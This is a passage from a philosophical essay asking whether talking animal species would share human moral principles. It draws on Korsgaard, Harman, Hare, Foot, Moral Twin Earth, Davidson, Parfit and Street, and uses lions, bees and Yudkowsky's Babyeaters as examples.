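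Korsgaard says in *Fellow Creatures* that a person is not just a tool for other people's ends, although we use one another all the time, as when we take a taxi. Unlike a taxi driver, a gazelle that the herd pushes out to the lions has not agreed to be used. Korsgaard also gives a reason to distrust the total saving of 7, arguing in her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace* that whatever is good must be good for someone. The saved effort is good for the lions and most of the gazelles but not for the lame one, and the pride and the herd do not together form a further creature for whom the whole 7 is good.

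The Kantian argument explains better than Singer's why the handover is wrong. But it works only if the lion values his own freedom because he can reflect, and not because he is himself or a lion. If he valued it for either of those reasons, he could admit that the gazelle can reflect as well as he can and still deny that he owes her anything.

### Harman's invaders

Harman thinks it may not make sense to tell such a lion that he ought to stop. He imagines intelligent beings from space who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman says it would be odd to claim that these beings ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong *of them* to do so. We would fight them, and we could call them terrible enemies and say it is bad that they kill people.

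The claim is about what Harman calls inner judgments, which are one kind of moral judgment. If I say that you ought to keep your promise, I imply that you have a reason to keep it, and that we both care about the sort of thing that makes it a reason. If you don't care about anything of that sort, my "ought" does not apply to you. More precisely, Harman (1978) argues in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or if they fail to accept it because of ignorance of the facts, poor reasoning or some non-moral defect of mind such as confusion.

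The gazelles could therefore say that lions are dreadful and that it would be better if there were none. But if the lions knew all the facts, reasoned well and still didn't care, the gazelles could not correctly say that a lion ought to have spared a gazelle's calf.

Many people will find this hard to believe. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes how his students respond to a version with invulnerable Martians. Some agree that the Martians would do nothing wrong by harming people. Others say the Martians ought not to do it. When he reminds them that these Martians have no reason to refrain, they reply that he must have meant no *selfish* reason, because they can't see how anyone could lack a moral reason not to hurt people. Harman takes this reply as a sign that a student is not a relativist, but he doesn't claim that it is confused.

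Harman's view depends on the assumption that reasons for action come from an agent's goals, desires and intentions. In the 1975 essay, he says he is assuming this and setting aside Kant's view that reason itself can motivate. So the invaders show what someone has to accept to reject the Kantian argument, but they do not refute it. Harman's alternative is fairly hard to accept, because it implies that a lion who cared a little about gazelles could act wrongly by eating one, and could escape the criticism by ceasing to care.

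Talking lions would probably not be as alien as the invaders. They might already condemn killing the young of a companion who had done them no harm, and a gazelle could ask a lioness why the same rule didn't cover gazelle calves. If the lioness had no answer that satisfied her, Harman could agree that she ought to change her ways, because the reason would come from her own principles. The gazelles could also appeal to a treaty to argue that the lions ought not to take healthy animals, but not to argue that they ought not to eat the lame.

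### Lions have to eat

The lions' best defence is that they can't live on grass, and it doesn't depend on power or on the meaning of "ought". In *Justice and Property*, a passage from his earlier *Treatise*, Hume described the lion as "very necessitous" because it is a carnivore. Philosophy Now's *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion* imagines aliens who imprison and slaughter humans for food without needing to. A lion could fairly say that he is not like those aliens, and that most humans who eat meat are more like them than he is.

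Hume thought that extreme need suspends the strict laws of justice. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, whoever owns it, and in a famine they may divide the bread by force. Lions might argue that they are always in such need, but if that suspends justice, it does so for gazelles too. A gazelle in danger could then save herself by telling hyenas where to find the lions' cubs, and the lions could not complain. Hume also limits people in such emergencies to what "humanity" permits, so his exception would not cover a lion who killed slowly for fun.

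His examples are also mostly about property, and grabbing a plank is different from eating a fellow survivor. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they had been close to starvation. The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. Many people would judge a hungry lion similarly. His need doesn't give him a right to the gazelle's body, but it makes him much less blameworthy for taking it.

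It is less clear what he should do instead. If Singer's principle gives the interests of both species equal weight, we must weigh one lion's life against the lives of all the gazelles he will eat, and the principle might require him to starve. It might not if, without lions, the gazelles would multiply until they starved. A Kantian who says the lion owes each gazelle a justification must admit that the lion may have none she could accept. But she may also have no argument that would persuade him to let himself starve. If so, no arrangement that keeps both of them alive could be fully just, and Hume's claim that justice is suspended in such conditions seems more reasonable here than it did for creatures who were merely weak.

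Need only excuses the killing that lions must do to survive, though. A lion who has just eaten can't appeal to hunger, and neither can lions who let their cubs practise on live calves when there is a carcass nearby. Lions readily eat animals they didn't kill, so talking lions could ask the gazelles where members of the herd had died of disease or old age, and hunt only when that wasn't enough food. The gazelles would have good reason to cooperate, and they wouldn't have to push a lame companion out of the herd.

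The lions also have some control over how much meat they need. A lioness can't help being hungry, but a pride that could plan ahead might be able to decide how many cubs to raise. If it raised ten more, it would need more gazelles every year for as long as those cubs lived. These ten would have the same excuse as any other hungry lion, but their parents would have a weaker one, because they could have foreseen how many gazelles would have to die to feed the cubs.

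## If another species' rules were very different, would they be moral rules?

Two biologists could agree on every fact about other species and still disagree about whether ethics converges, because they define ethics differently. Suppose they have studied twenty talking species, each with rules that its members put above everything else. In twelve species, the rules mostly protect members from harm and divide things fairly. In the other eight, they mostly concern which way to face when sleeping. If any overriding rule counts as ethics, all twenty species have ethics, and twelve of them partly agree with us. If ethics has to concern welfare and fairness, only those twelve species have ethics, and all of them partly agree with us. Ethics then converges wherever it exists, but only because of how we defined it.

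In *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, Midgley compares "moral" to a small carpet in an enlarged room, which people keep pulling about to cover the bare floor. She suggests working out where we need the word most. If a moral concept only has to judge conduct by a standard beyond the speaker's own interest, then whether lions agree with us depends on facts about lions. But this definition would also count the rules about sleeping as moral, and some philosophers think no such rule could be.

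### The Babyeaters

The science fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* is a useful test case. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat nearly all of their young.

A Babyeater may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest while the adults eat them. Their parents love them. The Babyeaters' ancestors farmed crystal for food and kept the whole tribe's young in one pen, but they couldn't grow enough to feed them all. Each parent gained by adding children to the pen, but the tribe gained if the adults thinned them out. So the tribes punished any parent who hid a child or favored their own.

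The emotions behind this rule later also supported honour, friendship and loyalty. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy". When the Babyeaters became able to limit themselves to one birth each, they chose not to.

Yudkowsky says he decided on the baby-eating first and invented the evolutionary explanation afterwards, so the story is not evidence that such a species could exist. It is still a good test of what we are willing to call moral. Many readers would disagree with the novelist Peter Watts, who describes the baby-eaters' civilisation as "undeniably moral" in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*.

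### What Hare's missionary understood

The British philosopher R. M. Hare would probably have agreed with Watts. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders have a word that they use as a general term of praise, as the missionary uses "good", but they apply it to people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps. Hare thought that if the missionary applied their word to people who are meek and collect no scalps, the islanders would understand that he was commending these people and would only find his choice odd.

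In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) point out that the example uses ugly stereotypes and set out the argument Hare built on it. If "good" meant "collects no scalps" in the missionary's language and "collects many scalps" in the islanders', the two sides would not be disagreeing when they called different people good. But they plainly do disagree. Hare concluded that the word means the same for both, and that its meaning lies in its use to commend.

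This method works well on the Babyeaters. In their first message, they point out that the humans have not kicked them and conclude that the humans eat babies. Taken literally, this is nonsense, but if "eat babies" is a term of praise, the message means something like "You didn't attack us, so you are good."

Hare later argued that a moral judgment guides the actions of anyone who accepts it, applies to every relevantly similar case, and overrides other considerations. Babyeater judgments meet all three criteria. Parents act on them despite loving their children, make no exception for their own, and expect the same of strangers. Nearly all the aliens in Babyeater fiction also eat their young. In some stories, wise elder aliens explain that no species could develop intelligence and cooperation in any other way. The Babyeaters therefore have their own convergence thesis, based only on their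 own species.

If Hare is right, it is fairly easy for a talking species to have ethics. Lions would only need some overriding rules that they applied consistently, and these could be about anything. Their rules would then probably have the same form as ours, but we could learn almost nothing from that about what lions approve of.

### Hedgehogs by moonlight

Philippa Foot thought that views like Hare's made it much too easy for a rule to count as moral. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) imagines people who insist that no one may run round trees left-handed or look at hedgehogs by moonlight. They apply the rule to everybody and urge it on others, but offer nothing further in its support. On a view like Hare's, this could be a basic moral principle. Foot found that very hard to accept, since even the people who obeyed the rule might admit that it was pointless.

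Foot compared moral words with "rude". Rude behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect. If a man says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think that anyone minds, he is only using the word, not expressing an unusual opinion about rudeness. She thought the same was true of someone who called an act a duty but saw no need to explain why it mattered.

Another of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. This can be a moral judgment only if some background connects the clasping with human good or harm, such as a belief that it keeps a demon away from the village. To be moral rules, a talking lion's rules would presumably need a connection with what is good or bad for lions.

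Foot considered the objection that she had simply decided to reserve the word "moral" for codes like ours. She replied that people who defend their rules in an entirely different way from us have something other than a morality, not a strange morality. Similarly, no language could have a word for etiquette that applied to rules each person made up for himself, and nobody thinks this is prejudice in favour of our own etiquette. She also accepted that we might draw the line in the wrong place. A test that excluded Friedrich Nietzsche, who said he wanted to increase suffering, would be wrong, because he defended suffering by connecting it with strength and individuality, whereas he could not have defended it by saying that it gives people lines on their faces.

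The Babyeaters originally had a defence that Foot could accept. Suppose ten parents put 1,000 young in the pen, and the tribe has enough crystal to raise ten. If the young share the crystal equally, each gets 1% of what it needs and they all starve. If the adults eat 990, ten live. Eating the young is horrible, but here it is very clearly connected with welfare.

Once the Babyeaters can limit births, ten parents can raise the same ten children without eating anyone, and the earlier defence fails. The Babyeaters now say that the sacrifice is the central truth of life, because it shows that parents can overcome their love for the good of the tribe. This defence is more like Nietzsche's. It appeals to strength and loyalty, and we can at least see why someone might admire those. Foot would still want to know what good the strength does, but she could probably accept that the Babyeaters are arguing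 about morality.

So Foot and Hare may well agree about the Babyeaters and disagree only about species like the eight that care how they sleep. Anyone who wants to exclude the Babyeaters needs a stricter test, such as requiring moral rules to give weight to the interests of every individual they affect. But then a species would have to accept one of our most controversial principles to count as having ethics, and it would be true by definition that all ethical species accepted it.

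Foot's own test guarantees only that a species with ethics cares about some kind of harm or benefit. She argued that a man who counts only harm to himself has left the moral discussion, much like someone who calls a plan "best" in a debate on common policy and then explains that he meant best for himself. But a lioness who tells her pride that a plan is best, meaning best for the pride, does not mislead her listeners or misuse the word, even if she leaves out the gazelles' interests.

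Lions with only hedgehog rules would have a very odd morality according to Hare and none according to Foot, but they would behave the same either way. It is more informative to ask whether lions would have overriding rules, whether those rules would concern harm, and whose harm would count.

### Moral Twin Earth

Hare took it for granted that the missionary and the islanders disagree. The American philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar assumption in an argument against a newer kind of moral realism, which treats "good" as a word like "water". Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, reconstruct this theory from the work of Richard Boyd and David Brink. It goes roughly like this:

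1. People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry. Their word referred to H2O all along, because H2O was the stuff that shaped how they used it.
2. Some natural property similarly shapes how people use "good", so that over time what they say about goodness tends to become roughly true of that property.
3. "Good" refers to that property, even if nobody has identified it yet.

Brink suggested that the property might have to do with the survival and flourishing of human organisms. Morality would then be part of the natural world, and we could investigate it much as scientists investigate anything else.

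The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. When someone there says "Water is not H2O," she is right, because her word refers to XYZ, and she doesn't contradict people on Earth who say it is.

Horgan and Timmons's version is called Moral Twin Earth. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) supposes that on Earth the property of maximising happiness shapes how people praise and blame each other, while on Moral Twin Earth the property of conforming to Kant's categorical imperative does. Otherwise, both peoples use "right" in the same way. They teach it to their children, argue about it and usually do what they call right. An Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. If the theory is correct, both could be speaking the truth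 about different properties, as two people in different countries can when one says "The president is a crook" and the other says "The president is not a crook."

Most people find it hard to believe that two species with very different rules would just mean different things by their moral words. The species seem to be giving different answers to the same question. As *Moral Twin Earth* notes, nobody has that impression about two groups who use "water" for different substances. Horgan and Timmons call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's use that real disagreements disappear.

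The same difficulty arises with other species. Suppose human flourishing shapes our use of "good", and the success of the tribe shapes the Babyeaters' use of their word. Then a human who says that eating children is not good and a Babyeater who says that it is could both be right, and they would not be disagreeing. Yet the humans on the starship are shaking with anger and believe that they disagree with the Babyeaters.

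Realists have several replies. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who think realists should accept that the two peoples don't disagree, whatever our intuitions. David Copp and others have suggested that the two properties might be different ways of doing the same job, such as meeting a society's needs, and that "right" refers to whatever does that job. This could work for two human-like peoples whose societies have similar needs. Whether it works for the Babyeaters depends on how we describe the job. If the job is keeping a tribe together, eating children would count as right, because it did that very well.

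Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, offers an Aristotelian reply, on which the meaning of "good" depends on the kind of thing being judged. A good knife is sharp and a good pillow isn't, but these standards don't conflict. A good human and a good Babyeater might differ in the same way. This is plausible enough for words like "healthy". But a human who objects to Babyeaters eating their children usually means that the children should live, not that the adults would make poor human beings.

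Plunkett and Sundell question the assumption behind the whole argument, that people have to mean the same thing to disagree. Suppose a pride has a rule that cubs eat first. One lioness uses "cub" for lions under one year old, and another uses it for lions under two. They argue about whether an eighteen-month-old is a cub. Each is right in her own sense of the word, but their dispute is real because it decides who eats first. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute, usually implicit, about how to use a word. A human and a Babyeater who argue about what is "good" could be negotiating over which acts the word should apply to, given that it guides everyone's behaviour.

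There is some evidence that people ordinarily use "disagree" this broadly. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two studies in which English speakers tended to say that two people disagreed when their intentions clashed, even though their beliefs were compatible. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, found that people will say that two speakers disagree about a moral question and yet deny that at least one of them must be incorrect. So the feeling that we disagree with the Babyeaters is only weak evidence that our moral words mean the same as theirs. We would have a quarrel with them even if no moral words existed, because they want to eat the children and we want the children to live.

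The convergence thesis mostly doesn't depend on whether another species' moral words mean the same as ours. Two species that guide their lives by very different principles have failed to converge, whether or not those principles contradict each other. The question of meaning matters more for Street's argument against realism, which relies on the very different moral judgments of imaginary creatures who evolved like lions. If their word "wrong" meant something different from ours, their judgments and ours could both be true, and it is less clear why theirs should make us doubt our own.

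### Which "ought" should we use?

A realist who accepts that humans and Babyeaters are both right faces a further problem. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the moral truths in both senses but still has to decide which set to act on. Suppose a human on the Babyeater planet finds a child hiding behind a rock. She knows that she ought to protect it and that, in the Babyeaters' word, she "ought-B" to hand it over. Both beliefs are true, but she can't act on both.

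The philosopher Matti Eklund points out in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) that it does not help her to say that she ought to do what she ought to do, because it is equally true that she ought-B to do what she ought-B to do. If she looks for a reason to prefer "ought", the Babyeaters can offer a "reason-B" to prefer "ought-B". Tristram McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

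Eklund says the problem is serious only for what he calls an ardent realist, who thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Other realists can accept that there are facts about what we ought to do and about what we ought-B to do, and that nothing further decides between them. Eklund suspects he may hold this view himself.

An ardent realist might say that our concepts are the privileged ones. If "privileged" means that we ought to use them, the Babyeaters can say that theirs are "privileged-B". If it means something purely descriptive, such as that our concepts pick out a more fundamental feature of the universe, it isn't clear why that should matter to someone deciding whether to hand over a child. In a review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson objects that Eklund spends only a paragraph rejecting the realist's natural answer, that our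 concepts pick out properties that are themselves normative. Eklund rejects it because the Babyeaters could make the same claim about their properties in their own terms.

A more promising answer is that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Any two words with exactly the role of "ought", including "ought-B", would then refer to the same thing. The humans and the Babyeaters would be talking about the same thing, and at least one side would be wrong. Hare's view of the missionary is similar, but this answer adds that there is a fact about who is right.

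But the Babyeaters' moral words do not have quite the same role as ours. They have no concept of forgiveness, and they punish those who fail to punish. The only excuse they recognise is a reasonable mistake based on too little evidence, and they accepted that one only after a war in which supporters of the scientific method killed everyone who rejected it. A human who judges that someone did wrong can still let it go, which a Babyeater would consider a further wrong. If a word's role determines what it refers to, their moral words and ours might refer to different things, and the human with the hidden child would be back where she started. Eklund calls this the "embarrassment of riches".

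McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, doubts that the answer would satisfy an ardent realist even if the roles were the same, arguing that a theory of how words get their reference does not show that reality favours anything. Eklund, in *Reply to Critics*, illustrates the worry with a song that only one person has ever sung. Her performance is automatically the best, but it may not be any good. He replies that the worry, if correct, is a problem for ardent realism and not for him, because he sees no other way to break the symmetry.

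That seems a fair response. But most people who object to eating children don't need an objective moral fact to back their objection before they act on it. The human behind the rock can protect the child because it is terrified and wants to live. She would need a further argument only if she wanted to show that the Babyeaters were missing something by their own standards.

### Could we understand a talking lion?

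Everything so far assumes that the humans have translated the Babyeaters correctly. On the starship, a computer program produces the translation in a few minutes, with an estimated 70% chance of being correct. Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion suggests that this is too optimistic, but philosophers disagree about what he meant.

On one reading, we could not translate the lion at all. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and that people who share a language have to agree in many of their judgments as well as their definitions. If a lion's life were different enough from ours, we could not connect his words with anything. This is hard to accept about actual lions. They eat, sleep, fight and look after their young, as we do, so we could surely work out some of their words, such as the one for "zebra".

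The sentences around the remark support a more modest reading. Just before it, Wittgenstein says that one human being can be a complete enigma to another. He says we discover this when we come to a country with entirely strange traditions. Even if we have mastered the language, we "cannot find our feet with them". He adds that this isn't because we can't hear what the people say to themselves. On this reading, we might know exactly what a lion's sentence meant and still have no idea why he would say it, or whether he was joking. The starship's crew are in this position, because by the second day they understand the word for "good" but are more bewildered than before.

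The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea that speakers could be too different from us to translate. Suppose a zoologist hears a lion say "grah" whenever zebras pass. "Grah" might mean "zebra", or it might mean "hyena" if the lion believes that zebras are hyenas. What the lion says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the zoologist starts out knowing neither. She can make progress only by assuming that the lion is mostly right about what is in front of him. Davidson called this the principle of charity, and thought that interpreters have no choice but to follow it. If a translation makes the lion wrong about nearly everything, the zoologist has a reason to reject it.

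If Davidson is right, any lion we can interpret agrees with us about a great many things. Davidson thought the agreement had to include values, though this is less obvious. He wrote that an interpreter tries to find a speaker consistent, a believer of truths and "a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. He later argued that we can't identify someone's values without finding many that we share. For example, to know that a lion is threatening us, we have to know something about what it wants, and we work that out by assuming it wants things that make sense to want.

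The crew reason this way. Their leader first asks whether anybody has a plausible interpretation on which the aliens do *not* eat their children. Nobody does, because the recordings show it over and over. Charity gave the crew a reason to look for another translation, but none fit the evidence.

The translation also preserves a lot of agreement. The Babyeaters value friendship and honour, return goodwill to those who don't attack, love their children and regard eating them as a terrible sacrifice. An interpreter needs a lot of shared values to make sense of a speaker, but she doesn't need any particular one. With enough of them, she can understand a disagreement about something as important as whether to eat children.

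Many of the values an interpreter has to attribute to a speaker aren't moral. To interpret a hungry lion, we have to suppose that he wants food and dislikes pain, but not that he minds causing pain to gazelles. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should look for beliefs and desires that make sense in a speaker's circumstances, even where they differ from the interpreter's own. This principle fits the lion better than one requiring strict agreement, because a human with a lion's teeth and stomach would presumably want to eat gazelles too. People have also had no trouble understanding the orders of human tyrants.

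Using charity to support convergence is somewhat circular. If we translate other species on the assumption that they mostly share our values, we will find that they mostly do. Davidson would answer that there is nothing more to what they mean than a good interpreter could learn. But an interpreter who has seen little of a species can still be badly wrong about it. When the Babyeaters met the humans, they interpreted them very charitably. They saw that the human ship could have fired on them and didn't, concluded that its crew were good, and assumed that the crew ate their own children.

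## Would reasoning lead different species to the same principles?

Suppose a human and a Babyeater understand each other's words perfectly, know all the facts, and still disagree about eating children. They have a hundred years to argue. If any two species in that position would eventually agree, then ethics converges through reflection. Rationalists expect something like this because they think reason either creates moral principles or can discover them.

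### What reflection requires of a lioness

Kant thought that the moral law binds every rational being because of what choosing involves. Korsgaard reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. An animal that can't reflect simply acts on its desires. A reflective animal can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act.
2. Pointing to another desire doesn't answer the question, because she can ask the same thing about that one.
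3. She therefore needs a principle. If her will is free, nothing outside it can impose one on her.
4. The only requirement left is that she adopt something that really is a principle, which she could accept as a law.

The fourth step is Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that we should act only on maxims we could will as laws. A maxim joins an act to its purpose, so the same act can be right or wrong depending on its purpose. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, refusing to return a weapon is wrong if you do it because you want the weapon for yourself, but right if you do it because its owner has gone mad and may hurt someone.

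This argument doesn't depend on having a human body or human feelings. Another version of the imperative is to treat "humanity" always as an end and never merely as a means. But Korsgaard explains that Kant identifies our humanity with our rational nature, so a lioness who could reason would have humanity in this sense.

Korsgaard points out, however, that the argument doesn't establish the moral law. It shows that a free will must have a law, but not whom that law must cover. A lioness who treats whatever she wants at the moment as a reason has a law of a sort. If her law covers her interests over her whole life, she is an egoist, and if it covers her pride, she is loyal to the pride. Only a law that covered all rational beings would be the moral law as Kant understood it. So far, then, reflection guarantees that talking lions would have principles, but not that they would have moral concepts,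 since an egoist's principle reduces to her own interest.

### From her own ends to the gazelle's

Korsgaard has a further argument that is meant to extend the law to everyone:

1. To decide which desires to act on, a reflective animal needs some description of herself under which she values her life, such as "mother" or "member of this pride". Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
2. She could give up any particular identity, but she can't give up all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything.
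3. She needs a practical identity because she is a reflective animal. If she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must think that it matters what reflective animals do, and so she must value her own humanity.
4. Other speakers are reflective animals too, and she must value their humanity as well.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard argues that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

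One objection is to the third step. A lioness may think that her cubs matter, and that they would matter even if her own capacity to value things were worth nothing. She uses that capacity to value her cubs, just as she uses her eyes to find zebra, but that doesn't make the capacity itself the thing she values. Korsgaard would answer that nothing is valuable until somebody values it, which a moral realist will deny.

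The fourth step has attracted more criticism. Consistency seems to require only that the lioness admit that a gazelle's humanity gives the gazelle reasons, just as her own gives her reasons. They could agree about this and remain enemies. Korsgaard accepts that consistency is not enough, and argues instead that reasons were never private. She borrows from Wittgenstein, who argued that there could not be a language that only one person could in principle understand, because there would be no difference between using a word correctly and seeming to. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. We can make people think by talking to them in a language they know, and someone who hears her name called has to make an effort to walk on as if nothing had happened.

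Suppose a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, says he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. If his objection would create an obligation because he is a person, yours does too. He could avoid this conclusion only by thinking that he is special, and Korsgaard believes he has already given up that idea by hearing your words as speech rather than noise.

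Understanding someone's reasons does not obviously give us a reason to help them. A chess player may understand why his opponent wants to exchange queens without acquiring any reason to help her. Korsgaard could reply that the players share a deeper reason, to have a good game, but lions and gazelles may share no such reason. If a gazelle shouts "Stop!", a hungry lion who knows the language can't help understanding her, but he might treat the shout only as information about where she is.

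*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* notes that critics have repeatedly attacked this part of Korsgaard's argument, and offers a replacement based on Adam Smith, who explained morality by our ability to sympathise with other people. In this version, if I value my own perspective and the reasons I see from it, I must value yours too. This may be a better argument for humans, but if it works only for those who can sympathise with the other party, lions could follow it only if their biology gave them some sympathy for gazelles.

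### Parfit's ideal conditions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit predicted moral agreement instead of trying to derive it from the nature of choice. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought that we recognise moral truths by intuition, and he conceded that this view would be hard to defend if people's intuitions would still conflict deeply under these conditions.

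Parfit's most impressive evidence was that three rival theories, once he had improved them, supported the same principles. These were the principles that everyone could rationally will, that nobody could reasonably reject, and whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit said that the theories' defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. But these defenders were all human and most had read the same books, so their agreement may not show that another species would reach the same principles.

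Parfit thought that moral truths, like mathematical ones, don't depend on who is thinking about them. That gives him some reason to expect reflective bees to agree with us. But his condition about distorting influences is difficult to apply to another species. If the bees still believed that drones should die, we could say that devotion to the hive was distorting their judgment, and they could say the same about our affection for babies. Unless we can identify a distortion by something other than the disagreement it leads to, nothing the bees concluded could count against Parfit's claim.

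### Does evolution undermine only partiality?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest one way to identify distortions. They start from a problem that Sidgwick couldn't solve. He found it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to promote everyone's good impartially, and he couldn't show that either principle overrode the other. Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that this "dualism of practical reason" kept Sidgwick from concluding that there is a single rational answer to what we ought to do.

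De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that a good defence of ethics against Street also resolves the dualism in favour of impartiality. In outline:

1. We should trust a moral intuition most if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if we can't explain it as the product of a process that ignores moral truth.
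2. Natural selection is such a process, and it easily explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives.
3. It does not explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, since ancestors who acted on that belief would have left fewer descendants.
4. Universal benevolence therefore survives, while egoism loses its support.

Although the argument is about humans, it extends to other species better than Parfit's does. Every species that evolved by natural selection would have some partiality to discount. Lions would have to discount their loyalty to the pride, and bees their devotion to the hive. Natural selection can explain both at least as well as it explains family feeling in humans. If each species set aside whatever had merely helped its ancestors to reproduce, they might all be left with the same principle.

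But they might also be left with nothing. Natural selection explains why animals think that pain is bad and that staying alive is good. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits these beliefs too. Universal benevolence would then require us to promote everyone's good, but we would not know what anyone's good was. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that we know from experience that pain is bad. Whether they are right also matters a great deal to Street's argument.

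The requirement of independent agreement is also harder to meet if other species count as careful thinkers. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, revisits the argument and still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones. But he is more sceptical overall, partly because thinkers who are equally well placed to judge disagree, and those thinkers are all human. If a reflective bee found universal benevolence no more self-evident than the duty to protect the hive, we would have a further reason for doubt.

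### Street's dilemma

Street uses her example of lions to support the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. She asks moral realists how that influence is related to the moral truths they believe in, and argues that their view faces problems whether they say there is a relation or deny it.

If natural selection has pushed our values in directions unrelated to the moral truth, Street argues, then relying on them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We could have ended up with so many other values that arriving at the true ones would be an extraordinary coincidence, so most of our moral judgments would probably be false.

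A realist might answer that reflection can guide us to moral truths, since people have spent thousands of years examining and correcting their values. But people can only correct some of their values by relying on others, which have the same evolutionary origin. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. She argues that scientific reflection avoids this problem because our ancestors needed fairly accurate beliefs about fires and predators to survive.

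The realist's other option is to say that evolution helped us to track moral truth. In correspondence with Street, Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. In her view, our ancestors' values spread because they led to useful behaviour. People who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true.

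This explanation doesn't require independent moral truths. It also shows how moral judgments helped our ancestors, whereas it is unclear how they could have gained by detecting a moral truth, which posed no physical danger as a predator did. And it explains judgments that many of us now reject, such as the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. An ability to track moral truth can hardly explain why people are so prone to a false belief.

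Other species could provide a test of these hypotheses that humans can't. If values spread because they were useful, species with very different ways of life should start with very different values. If evolution tends to produce minds that detect moral truth, species should agree on values even where their ancestors' needs differed. As far as we can judge from their behaviour, lions and bees fit the first prediction better, which is the one Street would make.

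Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. On the sort of view she has in mind, what we have reason to do depends on which of our values would survive reflection in light of the others. It is then no coincidence that evolution gave us values that are roughly right for us. But two species that started with different values could both reason perfectly and reach different conclusions without either being mistaken.

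### Three replies

Some realists answer that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we can apply to ethics as well as to finding food. We can do astrophysics, for example, even though understanding it didn't help our ancestors have more children. Street replies that grasping independent moral truths would require a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely to be an accidental by-product than the human eye is. *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism* objects that the comparison with the eye assumes what she needs to prove, and that biologists and psychologists have offered by-product explanations of many sophisticated mental traits.

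That objection seems fair, but a general ability to reason might still not lead different species to the same principles. It would help every species find contradictions and discover facts. It is less clear that it would give them the same starting points, and species that reason from different starting points can reach different conclusions without making a mistake.

The philosopher David Enoch accepts that natural selection didn't favour values because they were correct, but he suggests that a third factor explains why ours are roughly correct anyway. Suppose that survival is usually good. Natural selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so they will tend to value good things, even though the goodness of those things played no part in the selection. Reflection can then improve their values.

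Street would say that Enoch has assumed one of the judgments in doubt. Enoch can answer that we have to assume something, since nobody can defend all her beliefs at once without relying on any of them. But other species could use the same reply. Bees could assume that the survival of the hive is good, note that evolution has led them to value what helps the hive, and conclude that their values are roughly correct. If the reply works for us, it seems to work for them too, so we can't use it to decide who is right where the two sets of values conflict.

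Realists also appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks them whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature who has it doesn't dislike it. If it can, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug, come to enjoy the sensation, and still be in pain. It isn't plausible that the sensation would still give him a reason to stop it, although he would have other reasons to let the leg heal. But if a sensation has to be disliked to be a pain, the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitude.

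Street may be right about this, but her view would still support the convergence thesis. If disliking is part of what pain is, every species that feels pain already treats its own pain as something to avoid. Talking lions and bees would share this attitude with us whether or not realism is true. But Street is discussing only the badness of pain for the one who feels it. A lion can be certain that his own pain is bad and still see no reason to care about a gazelle's. Korsgaard was trying to close this gap.

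### The elephants and the hive

Suppose that talking elephants value individuals and talking bees value the hive. Both want to get things right and are willing to change their minds.
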